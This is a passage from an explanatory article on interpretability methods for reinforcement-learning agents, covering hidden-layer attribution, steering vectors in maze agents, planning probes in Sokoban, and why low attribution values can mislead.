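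Changing the environment is much easier in a game than with a car on a public road, where nobody can put an obstacle in front of the agent to see what it does. Atrey and colleagues suggest editing the recorded images in such cases. This makes some tests possible, but it has the same problem as perturbation maps, because an edited image may differ from anything the agent would really see. Their method is also unsuited to repeated tests on agents with memory, whose response to one change may depend on earlier changes.

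## The case for looking inside the network

In CoinRun and Pong, input maps highlighted the coin and the ball even though the agents had not learned to use them properly. Some researchers therefore study the hidden layers between the input and the output. If training has taught an agent to avoid something, researchers may be able to read that avoidance in these layers, and perhaps edit it to see whether the behaviour changes.

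### Attribution from a hidden layer in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers tried this on a PPO agent that played CoinRun well. The agent had no memory and saw one 64×64-pixel frame at a time. Only the coin gave a reward, so the value function estimated the agent's chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

The researchers split the network at a hidden layer. The first part, A, turns the frame x into that layer's activations, and the second part, F, turns the activations into a value, so V(x) = F(A(x)). They then computed integrated gradients for the activations instead of the pixels, with a baseline where every activation is zero:

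attribution = A(x) × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0). Each one is for a single channel at a single position in the frame, where a channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions. Suppose one channel responds to coins with strength c, another to buzzsaws with strength s, and F = 0.6 + 0.1c − 0.1s. If c is 3 and s is 2, the value is 0.7. The coin channel gets +0.3 and the buzzsaw channel gets −0.2, which add up to 0.1, the difference between the value and F(0) = 0.6. The researchers described positive attributions as good news and negative ones as bad news.

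The real layer has 32 channels, too many to show at once. The researchers reduced them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table as a combination of a few patterns with no negative entries. Each row of the table was one position in one frame, and each column was a channel. Because the method cannot handle negative numbers, they put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows. Most of the resulting patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel. To label each pattern, they looked at the patches of the game that activated it most strongly, and found detectors for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left and other objects.

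The researchers used the detectors to study the agent's failures, which they estimated occurred in about 1 level in 200. In a later test, the agent failed 73 of 10,000 levels. In one failure, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw by the time it came back into view. In another, the platform where the agent was about to land dropped out of view. The agent had no memory, so it could not respond to objects while they were out of sight. A viewer who saw only the collisions might think the agent had ignored these objects.

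The researchers also looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value function had predicted. At one such moment, the estimated chance of success fell from 94% to 85% for one time step. The buzzsaw detector had responded to the agent, which was crouching against a mottled background. A pixel map could have shown that the area around the agent mattered, but the hidden layer also showed that the network had mistaken the agent for a buzzsaw.

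However, the sign of an attribution can be misleading. Buzzsaws sometimes received positive and negative attributions at neighbouring positions. The researchers' best guess was that this happens when features occur together. If reaching the end of a level should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same value in every training level, but the second makes the wall look like something the agent would rather avoid. The coin's attribution is just as ambiguous, so a positive sign does not guarantee that the agent would pursue a coin moved away from the wall.

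### Blinding the agent to one hazard

To test whether the detectors did what their labels suggested, the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction in activation space that corresponds to a detector, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They built this matrix into the weights of the next layer, which was roughly the same as disconnecting one channel. They did not retrain the agent. The table shows the percentage of levels that each version failed, according to what it hit.

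| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw detector removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without the buzzsaw detector, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often, while its other failures hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the original agent used this detector to steer around buzzsaws. The second edit was a little less precise, because collisions with enemies moving right also rose about eightfold. Enemies can change direction, which may explain some of these collisions.

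The last row shows how much of the avoidance the edit removed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, and removing the detector raised it by 12.4 points, or 39% as much. Repeating the edit increased that share to about 50% before other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis did not find, so failing to find a detector for an object is weak evidence that the agent ignores it.

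### A maze agent that sometimes ignores the cheese

Researchers could look for neglect of a reward in the maze agents that kept going to the top right corner. In 2023, a group analysed one of these networks, which had 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese had always been somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes went to the corner and occasionally stopped somewhere else. In one maze, it came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner.

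The researchers focused on mazes with a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. They used 8,000 of these mazes to find out what predicts the agent's choice and another 2,000 to check the predictions. The agent reached the cheese in 69.1% of the second set. It was most likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, and less likely when the cheese was far from the fork. How often the agent neglected the cheese therefore depended on where the cheese was.

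About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers found eleven channels that followed the cheese when they moved it. Channel 55, for example, was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent slightly less likely to go to the cheese. Setting a single activation in it to +5.5 often drew the agent to the corresponding place in the maze, even though there was nothing there.

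This worked best towards the top right. One of the researchers later estimated, without running the statistics, that changing about eleven activations would send the agent to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

The group also found a way to make the agent neglect the cheese almost everywhere. They recorded the layer's 32,768 activations with the agent at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector:

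cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this fixed vector at every step the agent took. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random changes of a similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent. Researchers have since used the same kind of arithmetic to steer language models.

### A goal or only a location?

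Subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese at one location from the agent, which then often, though not always, behaves exactly as if the maze contained no cheese. This explanation fits two results better than the researchers' first idea, that the vector contains the agent's desire for cheese. If it did, adding the vector should have made the agent pursue cheese more, but it had very little effect. A vector from one maze also usually had no effect in another unless the cheese was in the same or nearly the same place.

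Channel 55 led to a similar disagreement. The researchers described it as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader replied that it might only encode where the cheese is, since changing that information would redirect any agent that wanted the cheese. One researcher answered that making the agent "think" the cheese is somewhere else counts as changing its motivation, because any motivation must eventually break down into simple computations like this one.

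In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. The table gives the average change in the agent's action probabilities over 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
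|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters for the first group and not for the second, as expected. But swapping the cheese channels changed the agent's behaviour even when the location stayed the same, and one researcher found the result weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were right. The channels probably carry mostly the cheese's location, along with some other information.

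This dispute matters for detecting avoidance. If a channel tracks the cheese, the network has detected it, which rules out the simplest explanation for an agent walking past, that the network missed the cheese. The channel alone is not enough to predict whether the agent will go to the cheese, because that depends on how later layers combine this signal with the agent's tendency to head for the corner.

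### Mazes that differ in one wall

In a later analysis of the same network, a researcher looked for the fault in those later layers by making pairs of mazes that were identical except for one wall. The route to the cheese led up from the agent's position in one maze and right in the other. Any part of the network with the same activations in both mazes could not be encoding the difference between the two routes.

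In the last convolutional layer, channel 121's activations added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Across many random mazes with the cheese in the training region, when this total was above 30, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. Channel 73 indicated right in the same way.

When the cheese was outside the training region, these signals no longer reliably indicated its direction, but the final layers still responded to them in the same way. The researcher selected mazes where the agent was at a fork and the total in channel 73 was above 30. The agent went right 98% of the time, as it did in training, but the cheese was to the right in only 33% of the mazes. In most of the others, the path to the corner went right.

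The researcher then put the cheese in the bottom right corner of 1,000 mazes, where going up would seldom help, and set channel 121 to zero. The agent found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% before the edit. This is direct evidence that the channel helped cause the agent to miss a reward it could have collected.

However, almost anything that discouraged the agent from going up might have helped in these mazes, so the result does not show that the channel stores a wrong goal. The fault is also not confined to one channel. When the researcher set 16 important channels to zero in one maze, the agent's behaviour changed a lot, but it still headed for the cheese. The analysis also does not explain why the channels point to the corner. The researcher guessed that the agent first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about the cheese, and that training stopped once the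 agent succeeded every time, before the old habit had disappeared.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Finding channels by eye works only when they are easy to recognise. An alternative is to choose a concept in advance and test whether the network represents it. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable.

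For every square, the researchers asked whether the agent would step onto it again before the end of the episode and, if so, from which direction. This gives five classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. A second concept used the same classes for the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

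They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a concept from a network's activations. The agent's network keeps 32 numbers for each square in each of its three main layers. If g is this list of numbers, the probe computes a score for each class k,

lₖ = wₖ · g

and chooses the class with the highest score. Each wₖ is a list of 32 weights, so the whole probe has only 160. A probe this small has little room to work out the agent's route for itself, so if it succeeds, the information is probably already in the network.

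For the agent's own movements, the probes had an F1 score of about 0.98 on NEVER. F1 combines how many of the relevant squares a probe finds with how often its labels are correct. Baseline probes given only the contents of the square scored 0.90. The gap looks small because the agent never returns to most squares, so the baseline could score well by labelling almost every square NEVER. The agent later stepped on about 17% of the squares the baseline labelled NEVER, compared with about 2% for the probes. On the four directions, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.84, while the baseline scored 0 on three and 0.23 on the fourth.

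Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses this information. They designed levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's own weights to the network's activations:

g′ = g + wₖ

They added the weights for NEVER on the squares of the short path and, on the first square of the long path, the weights for the direction leading onto it. The agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. With random weights of similar size, it did so in about 30% of cases, with wide variation. The same method made the agent push a box along an unnecessarily long route in 56% to 81% of cases.

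The edits were less successful without the NEVER part, especially for the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its path largely by avoiding the squares it has marked NEVER. If they are right, they created an artificial case of this avoidance by marking a good path as off limits.

### Could a probe detect learned avoidance?

The experiment suggests a way to detect learned avoidance, though this is an inference that still needs testing. In a game with coins, a researcher could train the same kind of probe and read its prediction for the coin's square before the agent moves. The experiment itself did not look for learned avoidance, and Sokoban has no optional rewards for an agent to neglect.

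A single prediction of NEVER would mean little, since the agent never visits most squares. The researcher would need to compare levels with and without the coin. Suppose the probe predicts NEVER for a square in 60% of levels where the square is empty and 90% of levels where it holds a coin. The difference would suggest that the agent plans its route to avoid coins. If the figure were 60% in both cases, the coin would seem not to affect whether the agent goes there.

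Counting the agent's visits to the square could reveal much of this, but a probe can also show the plan as it develops. The Sokoban agent performs several rounds of computation before each move, and in some levels the probes showed it planning to push a box through a corridor and then switching to a longer route that would work. A probe might likewise distinguish an agent that plans a route to the coin and abandons it from one that never plans such a route, even though both would behave the same way.

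The probe would not explain why the agent stays away from a square, because NEVER covers squares that are dangerous, out of the way or behind a wall. NEVER also describes what the agent is going to do, so even a perfect probe could not show that doing something else would have earned more reward.

It is uncertain how well the method would transfer to other agents. When Bush and colleagues trained a similar agent on Mini PacMan, where it eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, they found little sign of the original concept. Probes did better at predicting which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. That makes sense because the moving ghosts constantly force the agent to change its plan, but the researchers had to try several concepts before finding one that fitted. If a probe fails on a new agent, the agent may have no such plan, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong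 concept.

### An agent that avoided its goal

In another 2023 project, examining the network's weights helped explain avoidance that made no sense from the task alone. The agent was a small decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded games to choose actions that fit a requested return. It received a positive reward for crossing a grid to a green goal square and −1 for hitting a wall or a moving ball. Early versions avoided the balls but also tried to avoid the goal.

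The researcher traced this to the way the game encoded the grid for the agent. Each type of object had a number: 1 for an empty square, 2 for a wall, 6 for a ball and 8 for the goal. The network multiplied this number by a learned weight, so a ball had three quarters of the goal's effect through that input. If the weight for the square ahead were −0.5, a ball would contribute −3 to moving forward and the goal would contribute −4. An agent that learned to avoid balls would therefore also learn to avoid the goal, unless other inputs compensated.

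The game also gave each square a number for its colour. In a later version that did reach the goal, the weights for the square ahead were 0.27 for the object and −0.742 for the colour. The table shows what they add to the network's preference for moving forward over turning right.

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution to moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
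| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Ball | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

These inputs strongly discourage walking into a wall and encourage entering the goal, but they do almost nothing to prevent a collision with a ball. The agent avoided balls through one of the network's two attention heads instead. When the researcher replaced that head's output with its average, the agent walked into balls even when asked for a high return.

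The researcher fixed the early versions by showing them the final step of each recorded game more often during training. He also thought that giving each type of object a separate input would have prevented the problem. Neither change directly tests the explanation, because extra training on final steps would probably make any agent more willing to enter the goal. Training two agents that differ only in the encoding would be a better test. Still, an input map could at most have shown that the goal square discouraged the agent from moving forward. The weights suggested why, and pointed to a fault in the game's encoding rather than its rewards.

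### The price of looking inside

All these networks are small, and some suited the method unusually well. The CoinRun researchers used 5 convolutional layers instead of the usual 12 to make the network easier to interpret. Having fewer layers concentrated the object detectors in one of them. The Sokoban network has a set of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each one. The decision transformer had a single layer, and its author described the analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence.

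The work also takes a lot of human judgement. People labelled the CoinRun detectors, picked out the maze channels by eye and chose the Sokoban concepts. Bush and colleagues decided against attribution maps partly because reading them can be subjective, but a probe can detect only the concepts that someone has thought to train it on. In this respect, a probe is more like an intervention test than an attribution map, which might reveal an omission nobody suspected.

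The training environment may matter even more. The CoinRun researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged how many of each agent's detectors were interpretable. The average was 20% for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels also finished only about 63% of new levels, compared with over 99% for those trained on 100,000. An agent trained with little variety is more likely to rely on shortcuts, so the method may work worst on the agents that most need checking. The researchers consider the link between variety and interpretability highly unproven, and the two sets of ratings were far from consistent. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the detectors interpretable and the other judged 8.75%.

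## Does a low attribution mean the agent does not use the object?

Researchers who use attribution maps to look for learned avoidance have to decide what a low value means. The flippers had no relevance in the Pinball agent's maps, and Lapuschkin and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent ignored them. Yet their gradient maps of Breakout showed no attribution for the tunnels, even for agents that dug them. Supporters and critics of maps first disagree over whether a map alone can distinguish an object the agent ignores from one it uses.

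### Two cues that can replace each other

Suppose a game switches on a warning light whenever an enemy is near, and an agent has learned to retreat if it sees either one. Let x₁ be 1 when the enemy is visible, x₂ be 1 when the light is on, and f be the agent's tendency to retreat:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When the enemy and the light are both present, f is 1. If a researcher erases either one, the other keeps f at 1. The gradient is also zero, because the sum is 2 and a tiny change cannot bring it below 1. Removal tests and gradient maps would therefore both suggest that the agent ignores both cues, although it would stop retreating if both disappeared. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network of this kind in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to show that both types of method can miss inputs once an output has saturated.

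Shapley values handle this case by averaging over both orders of adding the cues. The first cue added raises f from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients also give each cue 0.5 if the baseline has neither cue. As the two cues fade in together, f rises until each is half visible and then stays flat, so each cue's gradient is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the rest.

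However, the result depends on the baseline. The baseline suggested in an earlier section is the same frame with only the suspect object erased. In this example, that baseline leaves the light on, so f never changes during the fade and the enemy's attribution is zero.

Intervention tests have the same weakness. If a researcher removes the enemy from the game but leaves the light on, the agent still retreats. The researcher can address this by removing objects together as well as one at a time. Testing every pair is practical, since ten objects make only 45 pairs, but an agent with three interchangeable cues would not react to the loss of any two of them.

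Saturation also occurs in large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that when researchers gradually brightened photographs from black, the output of Inception, an image classifier, levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness for most images. It also reports saturation in layers inside the network.

### Effects that cancel out

Shapley values and integrated gradients can miss objects that a removal test would catch. Suppose another agent advances when exactly one of two lights is on:

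g = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

With both lights on, g is 0. Switching off just one of them raises g to 1, so the agent's choice depends on both. But the first light added raises g by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0. The gradient for each light falls steadily from 1 to −1 as both lights fade in together, so integrated gradients also give 0.

| Value for each cue when both are present | f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) | g = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
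|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −1 |
| Removing that cue alone | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value, baseline with neither cue | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, same baseline | 0.5 | 0 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. If the model could be almost anything a neural network can represent, these attributions are not guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a change in a feature. In particular, an attribution of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues trace this partly to completeness, which forces the attributions to add up to a set total, and partly to the baseline, which makes the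 attributions depend on the model's behaviour on inputs far from the one being explained.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for any even number of yes-or-no features from four up, there are functions for which a relevant feature has a SHAP score of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero score.

Both results describe the worst case, so they do not show how often a trained agent will produce such a map. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For an agent, this could mean comparing its choices across many frames with the object present, absent and moved.

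### An object used only to cancel noise

High values can mislead as well. Suppose the picture in a game shakes. The ball's height on the screen is x₁ = s + d, where s is its true height and d is the shake. A fixed pillar moves on the screen only because of the shake, so x₂ = d. The agent can recover the ball's true height by subtraction:

x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

The pillar gets a weight of −1, as large as the ball's, although the pillar's position alone contains no information about the ball's true height. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same arithmetic to explain suppressors, inputs that are unrelated to the target but help a model remove noise from other inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that gradient methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights for linear models, so they attribute importance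 to suppressors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports the same problem in common methods for more complex models.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. The agent does use the pillar, and moving the pillar alone would change its action. But it would be a mistake to infer that the pillar predicts reward, or that the agent is trying to reach or avoid it. An agent might likewise use a hazard as a landmark without steering around it.

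The same pillar can also get a low value. Some methods multiply each input by its weight, which gives the pillar −2 when d = 2 and 0 when the picture is still. A researcher who looked only at still frames could conclude that the agent ignores the pillar.

### Maps that follow the brightness of the picture

A map may also depend more on the picture than on what the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful shortcut. In a second version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it did not help to tell them apart. The third version had no watermarks.

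The networks trained on the first version did use the shortcut. Their score on a standard classification measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal.

If attribution maps reflect what a network has learned, networks for which the watermark was informative in training should give it much more attribution than the others do. Clark and colleagues computed maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, its area got about twice the average attribution in all three groups of networks, including those trained without watermarks. Depending on the method, whether the test picture had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's attribution. Whether the watermark had been informative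 or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter with no access to the networks produced similar patterns.

They then repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks classified them about equally well. But SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the area of the bright watermark less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three groups, while the αβ version of LRP still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present.

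Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond mainly to features that stand out in the picture. They suggest this could explain some apparent successes, including maps of Atari games, where important objects often contrast sharply with a plain background. So a dim object may get a low attribution even if the agent avoids it.

An object's absence can also be informative. In the first version of the data, the absence of a watermark predicted a cat as reliably as its presence predicted a dog. Yet when the watermark was missing, its usual location got only about average attribution. An agent that retreats because its shield is gone might similarly produce an attribution map that highlights nothing where the shield used to be.

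The experiment tested one type of image classifier, not game-playing agents, and training had a small but consistent effect. It also does not overturn Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding about the copyright tag in horse pictures, which they confirmed by editing the pictures. Brightness also cannot explain why Beylier and colleagues found that agents given identical frames attended differently to the bricks. But the results make it risky to compare objects within a single map and conclude that the faintest one matters least.

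### Shares of a fixed total

Many maps divide a fixed total among the objects, so one object's value can fall because of a change in the others. In the first example, adding a third interchangeable cue lowers each cue's Shapley value from 1/2 to 1/3. With ten cues, each cue's value is 1/10, even though the agent would still retreat on seeing any one of them.

An object's percentage share can also fall because another object's attribution rose. If the enemy and a bonus both have an attribution of 2, each has a share of 50%. If the bonus's attribution then rises to 8, the enemy's share falls to 20%, although its own attribution is unchanged. In Breakout, agents shifted attention from the bricks to the ball and paddle early in training. Shares alone do not show whether the networks responded less to the bricks or only more to the ball and paddle.

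Reporting the original amounts next to the shares can help if they describe the same output on the same frames. Attention weights, such as those in the driving study, always add up to 1, so a larger weight on one input leaves less for the others. One driving agent gave the route half the share that another did, but this could be partly because the first agent responded more strongly to the road. A better comparison would be to remove the route from the input and measure how much each agent's driving changes.

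### Frames the agent has never seen

A perturbation map can give a low value to an object the agent uses. As noted earlier, perturbation methods show the network pictures the game could never produce. When a patch hides the object, the patch's own effect on the network's output can cancel the effect of losing the object.

In the earlier example with a path and an enemy, removing the enemy raises Q(advance) from −1 to 2. Suppose the researcher covers the enemy with a grey patch, and the patch itself lowers Q(advance) by 3. Q(advance) is then −1 again, so the enemy appears to have no influence. A patch can also make an ignored object look important, because the patch itself changes the network's output.

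If the game redraws the frame without the object, there is no patch, but the new frame may still be unfamiliar to the agent. A Pong agent, for instance, never encounters a court without an opponent. Moving the object to another place it occupies in ordinary play is safer, where possible. If the frame must be edited, repeating the test with several different fills can show whether the result depends on the edit.

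### Scrambling the network

Huber and colleagues tested the maps produced by five perturbation methods on DQN agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, using 1,000 frames from each game. In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recomputed the map after each layer. A map that depends on what the agent has learned should change considerably.

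Occlusion, RISE and SARFA passed. Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method failed because its maps barely changed when the output layer was random. This is a serious fault because the output layer converts what the network has detected into Q-values for actions. A map that hardly depends on that layer may show that the network has detected an enemy, but it is poor evidence of how the enemy affects the agent's choice.

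Huber and colleagues traced the fault to the formula, which combines the changes in the values of all actions. When they measured only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

LIME passed on two measures of similarity but appeared to fail on a third, which compares the edges in two maps. The probable reason is that LIME divides a frame into the same segments whatever the network's weights are, so the edges stay in place. More recent studies have found similar problems with measures of similarity:

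- *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity, one of the measures that Huber and colleagues used, citing evidence that such scores can stay deceptively high because patterns from the input survive the randomisation.
- *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical-image network whose built-in map kept a similarity of 0.963 on one measure after randomisation. But the overlap between the most important tenth of the image before and after was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

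This test only rules out methods that are largely independent of the network, so a method can pass and still produce a wrong map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends, in its checklist for reporting attributions, that researchers add at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. It also advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning solely on a method that fails the test.

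### Uncovering the important pixels first

The second test by Huber and colleagues starts with a frame completely covered by black or random noise. It then uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the output for the action should rise quickly and give a large area under the curve. The researchers measured both the Q-value and the action's advantage over the average.

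The table shows the average areas for Pac-Man. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
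| Original blurring method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME, SLIC segments | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches was the best method for the Q-value when the hidden parts were filled with black, but it did worse than a random map when they were filled with noise. The pattern reversed with grey patches. Scores also varied widely between frames, with a standard deviation of 3.2 for the score of 3.08.

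Against a black background, SARFA with black circles was the best method for the advantage in three of the four games, but LIME did better in Breakout. When the hidden parts were noise, random maps did better for the advantage than every method run with its original settings in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

This test is more informative about high attributions than low ones. In the example with the enemy and the warning light, uncovering the enemy raises f to 1, so then uncovering the light adds nothing. A map that gave the light zero attribution would therefore get a perfect score, even though the agent would retreat if it saw only the light.

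### The shields in Space Invaders

An object's attribution can depend heavily on the method. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) compares two versions of LRP on one frame of Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens and can shelter behind three shields. A standard version highlighted most of the aliens and all of the shields, while Huber's own version highlighted only the first row of aliens. He took this to show that the agent was not paying attention to the shields, and suggested that a good strategy might not need them.

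His version is designed to be selective. In the convolutional layers, each neuron passes all its relevance back to the one input that contributed most. If an alien contributes 5 to a neuron and a shield contributes 4.9, the neuron passes no relevance to the shield. The shield's low value may only mean that it contributed slightly less than the alien.

Huber also applied the randomisation test to this method, using Pac-Man agents. The maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those in the final layers, so they distinguished poorly between actions. The shields' low attribution value is therefore weak evidence that the Space Invaders agent ignored them. When Blüml and colleagues moved the shields by three pixels, the scores of two other types of agent fell, so shields can affect how agents perform in this game. Moving the shields for Huber's agent would test directly whether it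 uses them.

### Should a map explain the action or the reward?

These tests assume that a map should explain an agent's action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* that this is the wrong target, because agents are trained to maximize reward, not to take particular actions. A car that moves left by 0.12 and one that moves left by 0.15 may avoid the same collision and earn the same reward, so a map that must explain the exact action may include details that make no difference to success. Conversely, two agents may both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to dodge one, and a map that only matches actions would be the same for both.

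Their alternative trains a second network to produce a mask, m, which dims each pixel by a factor between 0 and 1. The original agent chooses one action from the full frame and another from the masked frame, and the environment returns a reward for each, r and r′. The mask network learns to maximise

−D(r, r′) − α‖m‖₁

where D measures the difference between the rewards, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and α sets how strongly to favour a sparse mask. The result should hide everything except what the agent needs to earn the same reward.

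Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in Duckietown, a driving simulator where the lane has a white line on each side and a yellow one in the middle. Matching actions highlighted all three lines, while matching rewards usually highlighted only the right-hand one. They then deleted one line at a time and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The agent's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line, and fell sharply without the right line.

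This is good evidence that the agent needs the right line, but it does not rule out that the agent also uses the others. The lane's width is constant, so each line's position indicates where the rest are, and the yellow and left lines may be substitutes for each other. Deleting both together would test this. The reward-matching method also tends to drop substitutes. In the example with the enemy and the light, a mask that shows only one cue preserves the reward and is sparser than one that shows both, so the other cue gets an attribution of zero.

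In another experiment, Yang and colleagues retrained the agent without the yellow line, and the action-matching method still highlighted it. They infer that the attribution must be false because the agent could not have learned to use the line. But a network can respond to something it never saw in training, so the line may have influenced the agent's actions.

They also report that the agent's actions on masked and full frames differed more when the lane had no yellow line, and less when it had two extra ones. They suggest that the line helps the agent locate itself precisely. If so, the agent uses the yellow line to steer even though it can earn the same reward without it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that matching actions helps people predict what an agent will do, and see the two approaches as complementary.

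The action is the right target for detecting an ignored object, because an ignored object has no influence on the agent's choice. Matching the next reward can miss an enemy that the agent is already turning away from but would not reach for several steps. The researchers also offer a version that matches rewards over several steps. With ten steps, the mask highlighted the lines further ahead.

### Which readings of a low value are safe

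A low value supports a narrow conclusion about one output, one frame and one kind of change:

| Source of the low value | Safe conclusion | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slightly changing the pixels would barely affect the output | Removing the object would change it |
| Removing the object alone | The output is about the same after that edit | The agent relies on the object when a substitute is missing |
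| Shapley values or integrated gradients | The object's effects average out near zero from that baseline | The agent's choice depends on the object |
| Share of a profile | Other objects account for most of the attribution | The object's influence is as strong as before |
| Mask that preserves reward | The agent can earn about the same reward without seeing the object | The object affects how the agent moves |

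An object that the agent ignores should have low attributions for every action in frames where it could matter, but this alone doesn't show that the agent ignores it. The attributions should also stay low when likely substitutes are absent, and the attribution method should have passed the randomisation test. Even then, moving the object in the game is a worthwhile check.

A low value also reflects only how much the agent relies on seeing the object, and the agent may still control it. The Pinball flippers stay in the same place, so an agent could learn when to press them by watching only the ball, much as the simulated arm could reach fixed buttons without looking at them. The flippers' pixels could then have no relevance even if the agent used the flippers constantly. This agent steered the ball by nudging the table, which is stronger evidence that it did without the flippers. Counting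 its flipper presses as the ball came down would show whether it did.

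## Was there anything to gain, and does the agent ever meet it?

The Pinball agent may have lost nothing by ignoring its flippers. An attribution map shows how much an object influences the agent's choice, but not how much return the agent loses by ignoring it. Most maps also come from states the agent visited, so they show little about objects that its policy keeps it from encountering.

### The cost of avoiding an object

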